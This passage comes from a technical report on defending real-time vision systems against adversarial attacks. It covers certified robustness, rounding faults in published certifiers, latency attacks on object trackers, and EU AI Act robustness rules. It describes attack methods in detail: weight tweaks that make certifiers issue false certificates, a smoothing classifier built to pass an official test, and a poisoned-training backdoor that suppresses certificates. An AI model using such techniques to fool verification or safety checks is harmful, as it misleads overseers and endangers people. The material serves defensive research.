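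Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong, and they often misclassified them too, because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Removing 727 images that they judged no longer to match their labels raised the network's score to 79.49%. Three people from the same laboratory are a small sample, but their result agrees well with the ceiling the formula predicts.

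Progress since then seems to have been slow. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this network first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of only 27% to 64% for robust networks on the same test, and it is unclear why this range excludes 73.71%. The same paper finds that robust networks are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary networks of the same design. An operator has to accept this lower accuracy on every input, even though the defence adds no time.

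### Generated images also help certified training

Generated training images increase the cost of preparation but add nothing to the run time. Hu and colleagues trained the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network with and without them:

| Dataset | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
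| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain grows with the radius, from 6.0 points at 36/255 to 11.6 at 108/255. Without generated images, large networks start to memorise the training set, and certified accuracy on new images falls.

Generated images can replace real ones in adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images and got 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, above the previous record. The generator still has to learn from real photographs. Teams can reuse a published set of generated images, as Hu and colleagues did, instead of making their own.

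### Costs and guarantees by family

The table below gives training compute relative to ordinary training of the same network. The figure for interval training is an estimate that adds the compute for the ordinary loss and the interval bounds. The accuracies come from different datasets, norms and radii, so they show what each family typically achieves but can't be used to rank the families.

| Family | Training cost | Passes per input | Guarantee | Typical accuracy |
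|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | About 9× per step | 1 | None | 73.7% under AutoAttack (CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255) |
| Diffusion purification | Classifier unchanged, but needs a diffusion model | 1 to 200 denoising steps, plus the classifier | None | Below 17.2% under repeated attempts (CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255) |
| Randomized smoothing | About 1×, with noisy images | 100 to predict, up to 100,000 to certify | L2 radius, usually with a 0.1% error rate | 37% to 54% certified (ImageNet, L2 radius 1) |
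| Interval training with verification | About 3× per step, more with an attack | About 2 for an interval check, seconds to minutes for a complete verifier | Proof for each certified input | 35.5% certified by a complete verifier (CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255) |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 1.1× to 2.4× in one study | 1 | Proof for each certified input | 22.4% certified (ImageNet, L2 radius 1) |
| Property-enforcing networks | Varies, and some designs call a solver | 1, plus a correction | The stated rule holds, sometimes to a tolerance, but answers can still be wrong | 96.7%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network (aircraft collision avoidance) |
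| Language-model probes and classifiers | Separate training, main model unchanged | Under 1% extra computation in the cheapest system | None | 1 high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attack attempts |

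## Do the guarantees survive rounding errors?

The certificates in the table above rely on theorems about real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of almost every addition and multiplication. On normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, these rounding errors are usually too small to matter. But someone who controls the network can exploit them to get certificates for images that are not robust.

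### How rounding changes an answer

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Class A's score is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 100.8 and class B's is 100 + 0.6 = 100.6, so the classifier should choose A. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. It rounds B's 100.6 to 101, so the classifier chooses B. In practice, 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits and 16-bit ones keep about three.

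Because of rounding, the computed network also has no Lipschitz constant. The three-digit computer turns 100.49 into 100 and 100.51 into 101, so two inputs 0.02 apart give outputs 1 apart. Moving the inputs closer together on either side of 100.5 makes the ratio of output difference to input difference arbitrarily large.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding affects both the network and the program that computes the certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits errors in certified radii to find adversarial examples inside them, both for linear classifiers and for a network checked by a prominent verifier. The paper's remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact value always lies between them. Many verifiers don't account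 for rounding, and Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum among those that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

### Faults in GloRo's code

GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class, comes with code that computes Lipschitz constants and issues certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three ways to make this code certify images that are not robust (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

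One test started with an ordinary MNIST network, trained to 98.45% accuracy without any robust training. The weights of the second-to-last layer were then repeatedly halved and those of the last layer doubled. The two changes cancel, so the network was no more robust than before. But the certification code's estimate of the Lipschitz constant became far too small, and it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images in the 10,000-image test set.

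The cause was a safeguard against dividing by zero. The code repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. If the length is far below 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is much shorter than 1, and the error builds up. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code's estimate was about 6% too low.

The code also mishandled ties. When looking for the runner-up, it left out every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up remained and the code certified the image at any radius, even though such an image lies exactly on the boundary between classes. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent, without changing the network.

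Rounding caused the remaining fault. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that the 32-bit format can store at full precision, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every input at every radius.

### Estimating the constant from below or above

Those faults can be fixed, but a more basic problem is that the code's method can underestimate each layer's constant. It uses the power method, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, where W is the weight matrix. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is then ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which W stretches v. This factor can never exceed the largest possible stretch, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large.

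Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the constant from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the largest singular value, and repeats this several times. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the largest singular value. Finally, the method takes one square root for each squaring to get the estimate.

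Take a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so that its true constant is 2. With v = (1, 1) as the starting vector, the estimates are:

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Small errors compound over many layers. If a network had 20 such layers and the program stopped after one step of the power method, the product of the constants would be 36% too low and every radius 57% too large. If the starting vector happened to be (0, 1), the power method's estimate would stay at 1 however many steps the program ran.

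Brau and colleagues note that the same concern applies to other designs, since spectral normalization also relies on the power method. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for the finished network.

### A certifier with a checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote such a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks proofs about code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the radius can change the network's answer. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so it has no rounding errors of its own that could make the constant too small.

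Computing the constants is slow but only has to be done once per network. On a laptop, it took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output then takes about 8 ms, including reading and printing text, regardless of the network's size. That would fit within the camera's spare 20 ms.

Using the verified certifier instead of GloRo's code barely reduced the share of images certified. On MNIST, at an L2 radius of 0.3, the share fell from 95.76% to 95.74%, and on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.141, it fell from 46.42% to 46.12%. However, the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 57.7% accurate on clean images.

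### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network's own arithmetic is exact. Rounding can make a certificate false, even though a Lipschitz bound usually overstates how sensitive a network is. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had tested. In 32-bit arithmetic, these certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the standard radii, a search for ordinary 8-bit images that would disprove a certificate found none.

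Murray got a different result after changing the weights. One change added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding destroys information, just as the three-digit computer turns (0.4 + 100) − 100 into 0. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the Dafny certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but the search now disproved 24 of those certificates. After similar changes to other networks, it disproved 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 (7.9% of those issued) on CIFAR-10.

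Murray's own certifier allows for rounding by requiring, for each competing class,

m − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m is the winner's computed lead over that class, and L is the fastest rate at which the lead can change in exact arithmetic. E₁ is the most the rounding error in the lead can be for the original image, and E₂ is the most it can be for any image within ε of it. In the earlier example, m is 0.30 and Lε is 0.20 at a radius of 36/255, so the certificate holds if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.10.

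The program finds these limits layer by layer. If the values entering a layer are off by at most D, the values leaving it are off by at most

α · D + β,

where α is slightly more than the layer's largest singular value and β covers the layer's own rounding, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. With β = 0.001, eight layers give a total of 0.008 if α is 1, but 0.255 if α is 2. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

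The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, which Murray developed with Claude Code and ChatGPT, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The certifier rejected every false certificate from the searches. It runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic while tracking the rounding error, which cut the preparation for the CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds.

### Speed and accuracy compared with ERAN

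Murray compared this certifier with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that puts linear upper and lower bounds on each neuron. ERAN ran on an A10 data-centre GPU and the new certifier on a laptop's processor. The "exact" columns give certified accuracy ignoring the network's rounding, and the "32-bit" columns take it into account.

| Network | Hidden layers and neurons | L2 radius | New certifier, exact | New certifier, 32-bit | Time | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit | Time |
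|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 layers, 1,024 | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 2.0 ms | 97.09% | 96.73% | 92 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 layers, 1,664 | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 3.8 ms | 49.43% | 17.49% | 204 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers, 1,536 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 5.7 ms | 41.26% | 3.00% | 172 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 8 layers, 1,536 | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 3.5 ms | 74.46% | 52.13% | 142 ms |
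| EMNIST, 47 characters | 8 layers, 4,096 | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 7.7 ms | 54.54% | 0.69% | 547 ms |

ERAN had two advantages in this comparison. It checked a smaller region, an L-infinity box inside the L2 ball, and Murray had modified it to count less rounding error than a sound verifier must. But all five networks were trained with GloRo, which rewards the kind of bound that the new certifier uses, so ERAN might do better on other networks.

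The CIFAR-10 network lost over half its certified accuracy to rounding, while the 62-character EMNIST network, with hidden layers of the same sizes, lost less than one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 but only 35 times for this EMNIST set. Before deployment, engineers can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the error instead of assuming the worst case. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy to 27.52%, and the check took 14 ms.

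In networks with five hidden layers, trained on particle-physics data, widening each layer from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the share of certificates lost to rounding from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

### Noise that reveals its source

Voráček and Hein (2022) expected rounding to cause little trouble for Lipschitz-bounded networks, but found a more serious fault in randomized smoothing (*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*). Their example is a classifier for a single brightness value x that returns 1 if (x − a) + a equals x, with a = 210/255, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1.

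On the three-digit computer, a is 0.824. Adding noise of 0.00123 gives 0.825, which passes the test. Adding the same noise to a black pixel gives 0.00123. Subtracting 0.824 then gives −0.823, and adding it back gives 0.001 instead of 0.00123, so the test fails. The test therefore identifies the original pixel from the last digits of its noisy copy.

With ordinary computer arithmetic and σ = 0.5, almost all noisy copies of a passed the test, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore outputs 1 at a and 0 at 0. These points are 0.82 apart, yet the usual calculation with 100,000 votes certifies a radius of 1.9 around a.

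The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of neighbouring images overlapping, and rounding can separate them almost completely. Voráček and Hein showed that a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 in each colour value, for which the chance that a noisy copy of one could also come from the other is about 2 in 10 million. They used this to build a classifier that sorted 1,000 test images into two groups with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company could use such a classifier to pass an official test if it knew the test images.

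### Drawing noise in whole steps

Their repair rounds every noisy image to whole brightness steps before the classifier sees it. The program calculates the probability of each whole-number result to high precision and draws the results directly, using random integers. This avoids the rounding errors that come from generating noise and adding it to the image. The theorem then applies to the rounding and the classifier together. In the one-pixel example, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

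On ordinary networks the repair changed certified accuracy very little. With σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, it was 60.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.2% for the standard method. The times per image on a Tesla V100 GPU were:

| Dataset | Votes | Standard smoothing | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
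| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Reusing the noise is fine for a fixed test set, although one unlucky draw can then affect many images. It is riskier in a deployed system, because the 0.1% error rate assumes that the image doesn't depend on the noise. An attacker who learned the stored noise could search for an image on which it produces misleading votes. The system would therefore have to keep the noise secret or draw new noise. Drawing noise is slow, but Voráček and Hein regard this as a matter of implementation.

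### Low-precision training and quantized networks

LipNeXt, the largest Lipschitz-bounded network, trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Hu and colleagues regularly reset its weight matrices to orthogonal ones, but give no bound on the rounding error that remains. If each of 64 matrices stretched its input by 0.1% too much, the network's Lipschitz constant could be 1.066 instead of 1, and the stated radii would then be 6.6% too large. Engineers could correct for this by running Gram iteration on the stored weights and dividing by the result.

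That correction doesn't cover rounding while the network runs. Murray's bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to each neuron, multiplied by the format's largest relative rounding error, is far below 1. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network in the 16-bit format float16, this product is 3,072/2,048, or 1.5. Neither this certifier nor ERAN could certify any images in float16. LipNeXt's largest version has 5,792 channels, so the product would be about 23 in bfloat16 but 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic.

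These are worst-case bounds, and real errors are usually much smaller. The false certificates that Murray found in float16 had radii of up to about 0.009, compared with the usual radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). Many chips also add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which reduces the error, but the theory does not yet cover this.

Quantization, which stores a network's numbers as small integers to save time and memory, can cause larger errors. Suppose a layer rounds 1,024 values between 0 and 1 to steps of 1/255. Each value can move by up to half a step, so together they can move by up to 0.063 in L2 distance. If the remaining layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the lead of the winning class can change by up to 0.089. This error can occur on both the original image and the altered one, so the certificate must allow for a total of 0.18. In the example with a lead of 0.30, only 0.10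 is left at radius 36/255, so quantizing a single layer could void the certificate.

Rounding in the network doesn't invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the theorem behind it holds for any classifier, including a quantized one. The votes have to come from the quantized network itself, with noise drawn in whole steps.

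## What does deployment in a real-time system require?

A certificate that accounts for rounding is still of little use if it covers the wrong kind of attack or arrives after the deadline. Before relying on a defence, engineers need a threat model and perturbation radius relevant to the application, a limit on worst-case delay, enough memory and power on the device, and a plan for handling flagged inputs.

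### Choosing a threat model and a radius

A threat model describes what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. Most certificates assume that the attacker can alter every pixel in the image, but only slightly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report a common criticism that this attacker is both too weak and too strong, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small and few of them control every pixel.

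A sticker on a road sign might change 100 pixels of the camera's image by 0.5 in each of the three colour channels. The L2 length of that change is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7. This is about 60 times 36/255, the usual certification radius in papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks, so a masking defence suits this threat better.

Rotating or shifting a picture also changes many pixels by large amounts, although the picture looks almost the same to a person. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover such changes. Mangal and colleagues point out that researchers can instead limit the angle of rotation and certify every angle within that limit.

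The threat model should also include the rest of the system. Gu and colleagues cite work in which attacks on an object detector needed a success rate above 98% to change the output of the tracker that used its detections. If a car acts only on tracked objects, a detection error in a single frame may do no harm.

A radius means little unless we know how far apart the images are. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 around a given image might contain all the clean images in a dataset or none of them. Operators can measure these distances in their own data. If the two closest images of different signs are 4 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at a radius above 2 around each. To find out whether a smaller radius is useful, operators can photograph signs with and without realistic alterations and measure the distance between the photos.

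### How attackers make a system late

A latency attack changes an input so that the system takes longer to process it. The answer may stay correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy can miss the attack. The attacker may need only one input of ordinary size, rather than a flood of requests.

Gu and colleagues explain that most of these attacks create extra work inside the system. Many object detectors propose a large number of boxes, then compare them and remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. An attacker who fills the image with phantom objects to produce ten times as many boxes can therefore increase the number of comparisons about 100 times.

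Phantoms can also overload the tracker, which matches new detections to objects from earlier frames. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. In a driving simulator, about 95% of runs under SlowTrack ended in a crash, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

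If an attack slows one stage by a factor of A, and that stage normally takes up a share f of the total running time, the whole system slows by a factor of

1 + f · (A − 1).

The camera system takes 13 ms per frame without a defence, which leaves 20 ms to spare. If removing duplicates takes 1 ms of the 13, an attacker has to make that stage take more than 21 times as long to cause a missed deadline. If engineers use 15 ms of the spare time for a defence against wrong answers, the attacker only has to make it take more than six times as long. A slow defence can therefore make it easier to cause a missed deadline, even if the defence itself always takes the same time.

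### Why fixed running times are safer

A method that stops early on easy inputs runs faster on average than in its worst case, but an attacker can look for inputs that take the maximum time. This applies to purifiers that repeat until an image looks clean, smoothing that stops once it has enough votes, and verifiers that split hard cases. The check for a Lipschitz-bounded network and the interval check do the same arithmetic for every image, so an attacker can't make them do extra work.

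Giving one stage a fixed running time doesn't prevent an attack from slowing the stages after it. Gu and colleagues describe TrackFlood, an attack on detectors that need no duplicate removal. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker behind them slowed down. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and the ByteTrack tracker, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long but still met every 33 ms deadline. With perturbations of up to 32/255 and another tracker, the slowdown reached a factor of 13.54 and the system missed every deadline.

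The same number of operations can take different amounts of time, because memory access and other programs affect how fast the hardware runs. Proving a worst-case time requires analysing every permitted input and every state of the software and hardware, which is especially difficult on GPUs.

Engineers can limit the work in a slow stage by capping the number of objects that enter it, but a cap on its output may not help. For example, one widely used detector program keeps at most 300 objects by default, but it applies this cap after removing duplicates, so the cap does not shorten that step.

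TrackShield, a defence for trackers, applies its caps before the matching step. Under the SlowTrack attack, the caps alone cut tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 ms, and the full defence cut it to 6.27 ms. The share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%, and the defence added about 1 ms per frame. But it did not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack, and its designers did not test an attack adapted to it. Caps can also discard real objects in a crowded street.

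A timer can stop the computation at the deadline and pass the frame to the fallback. This limits the delay, but the attacker can still prevent the system from returning an answer.

### Training an object detector to stay fast

*Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial training against latency attacks. The method creates phantom objects and trains the detector to ignore them. It concentrates on the background, because creating a phantom on empty road or sky takes a smaller change than creating one on top of a real object.

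They also measure how many candidate boxes the hardware can process in time. If C is the number of boxes, the deadline requires

α · C²/S + β · C/B < T − T_network,

where S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B is the rate of data transfer between the GPU and the main processor, and α and β are constants measured on the device. T is the deadline and T_network is the time the network takes before duplicate removal. (The solution for C printed in the paper has a sign error, so engineers should solve the inequality themselves.) Comparisons take most of the time on small devices, while data transfer matters more on large GPUs. This explains how the attacks could push even an A100 past the limit for 30 frames a second.

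On a Jetson Orin NX, attacks slowed the detector to 13 frames a second, or about 77 ms per frame. The defence restored it to 43, or 23 ms per frame, which would meet the camera's deadline. The defence adds no computation at run time, but it makes the detector less accurate on ordinary images. The table gives scores for how well YOLOv5s, a small detector, finds and locates objects.

| Images | Training | No attack | Under the Overload latency attack |
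|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs (VOC) | Standard | 73.3% | 4.5% |
| General photographs (VOC) | Defended | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| Driving scenes (BDD) | Standard | 50.7% | 4.7% |
| Driving scenes (BDD) | Defended | 34.6% | 26.5% |

The paper's text highlights the detector's loss of 4.4 points on general photographs. The detector lost 16.1 points, almost a third of its score, on driving scenes, which are closer to the camera's task.

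The defence also gives no guarantee. Its limit applies to the average number of boxes, so individual images can exceed it, and a system with a hard deadline would still need a cap or a timer. Wang and colleagues tested the defence only against three existing attacks, and an attack adapted to a defence can be much stronger. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which adapted attacks defeated all twelve image-cleaning methods tested.

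### Memory and power

Running several copies of an image in parallel saves time but little energy. Suppose the camera's chip draws 15 watts while it computes. A 10 ms forward pass then uses 0.15 joules, and one pass per frame at 30 frames a second uses 4.5 watts on average. A defence that needs two more passes per frame raises this to 13.5 watts. A 50 watt-hour battery would last less than four hours instead of about eleven.

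Methods also differ in how much memory they need. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing needs only enough memory to hold the model, while propagating bounds through a large network can take a lot of GPU memory. If the fallback is another network, the device should keep it in memory too, because loading it after an input is flagged could take longer than the deadline allows.

Attackers can also try to drain the battery with "sponge examples", which are inputs that raise a model's energy use. These inputs either give the model more to process or leave fewer zeros in its calculations, which matters on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The original study reported that sponge examples often raised the energy use of language models about 30-fold. A later study could not reproduce the original results and found an increase of at most about 3% on image classifiers.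 For the camera, the defence's own energy use is probably the larger problem.

### What happens to flagged inputs?

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 1,800 frames a minute, so a 5% flag rate sends 90 frames a minute to the fallback. Checking them by hand at two seconds each would take three people working without a break.

The distribution of flags over time also matters. At 72 km/h, a car travels 67 cm between frames, so a tracker can usually bridge one missing answer. But neighbouring frames look alike, so flags are likely to come in runs. Ninety flags in a row would leave the car without a certified answer for three seconds, or 60 metres. Engineers should measure the longest run of flags as well as the average rate.

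Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish fallbacks that give worse answers from those that take more resources or give no answer. If the system flags a share a of its inputs, its average accuracy with the first kind is

(1 − a) · (model's accuracy) + a · (fallback's accuracy).

If a model is right 95% of the time and a simpler fallback that handles flagged frames is right 70% of the time, flagging 5% of frames gives an overall accuracy of 93.75%. If an attacker gets every frame flagged, accuracy falls to 70%.

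With the second kind, the average cost is

(model's cost) + a · (fallback's cost).

If the model takes 10 ms per frame and a slower verifier takes one second, flagging 5% of frames for the verifier raises the average to 60 ms per frame. The system would fall behind the camera even though 95% of frames need only 10 ms.

An attacker can force flags at run time by moving images closer to a different answer, as with Counter-Attack. Lorenz and colleagues found that an attacker can also tamper with the network during training. They added 1% more training images, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. On MNIST, with training designed for certification at an L-infinity radius of 0.02, the certified share of images with the square fell from 97.2% to 33.8%. For images without the square, it fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.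 Across their experiments, such attacks cut the certified share by up to 95 percentage points.

At a radius of 0.05, the attack hardly reduced the number of certificates, and 93.6% of images with the square still received one. But networks trained this way classified only 8.8% of such images correctly on average across the five radii tested. Many of those certificates must therefore have been for wrong answers, which the system would have accepted without using its fallback.

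The fallback has to handle every frame, because an attacker may be able to get nearly 100% of frames flagged. For a car, the fallback could be to slow down and stop safely. An attacker could then stop the car with a sticker, which is less dangerous than a wrong answer in most places but not on a motorway.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because an adversarial example can have a certificate too. If an attacker changes a picture of a stop sign so much that the network confidently classifies it as a speed limit sign, small further changes won't alter that classification, so the certificate is valid. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the image. In their view, only the absence of a certificate gives an operator reliable information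 to act on.

This argument doesn't apply to attackers who stay within the certified radius. If the image that arrives is certified at radius ε, every image within ε of it gets the same answer. That includes the original if the attacker moved it by no more than ε, so the attacker has not changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is largely about whether real attackers will stay within the radius.

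They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a certified radius of 0.2 can skip smaller changes, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Hiding certificates helps less if the attacker has a copy of the network and can compute the radius. They also worry that operators who trust a "guarantee" will neglect other protections, and that research code is not ready for products. The rounding faults in published certifiers support the concern about research code.

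Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates offer a way out of the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. If a network has 70% certified robust accuracy on a test set, its accuracy in use should be at least about 70% under any attack within ε, including attacks not yet invented.

Their proof assumes that the images in deployment, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the test images. It also assumes that images with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, and that a change of up to ε never alters the correct label. The white squares in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues violate the first assumption. Run-time certificates still make some of the damage detectable, because the system issues fewer of them.

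Mangal and colleagues agree that small norm-bounded changes are only part of the problem, but consider robustness to them a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

They also argue that accuracy and certified robustness don't have to conflict. If the classes are far enough apart, some function with a bounded Lipschitz constant is both perfectly accurate and robust. But this result doesn't provide a way to train such a network, and LipNeXt's 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet suggests that current methods are far from producing one.

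The case for certificates is strongest when attackers must keep their changes invisible, for example when they upload a picture that a person will also see. It is much weaker for road signs, because drivers are used to seeing dirt and stickers on them and may not suspect a visible attack. A certificate can still protect the camera against small changes, but it doesn't replace a safe fallback or defences against patches.

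### Evidence from real use

There is little evidence of how these defences perform in the field. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still described certification research as being at a low level of technology readiness. The Jetson measurements show that some defences against latency attacks can run fast enough on small computers, but not how those defences perform in traffic.

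Gu and colleagues' main table of attacks on vehicle perception lists no attack tested in a full on-road deployment. The closest was tested on a real vehicle in a closed setting, where false messages from another vehicle raised processing time to more than three seconds per frame. They also found no defence shown to limit the effects of an attack across a whole system.

Measurements of adversarial defences in daily use seem even scarcer for medical imaging and network intrusion detection. Language-model classifiers are the main exception, since Anthropic runs them in its products and has published how often they block ordinary requests.

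### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text of the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an "appropriate" level of all three throughout their lifetime, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans.

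The article names adversarial examples and requires security measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. It doesn't specify a radius, a certificate, a maximum delay or how many attacks a system must withstand. A system that flags doubtful inputs and has a safe fallback seems to fit the wording. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

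The requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date by which all the Act's main provisions will apply. The delay leaves time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply, and these may define more precisely what counts as appropriate robustness.
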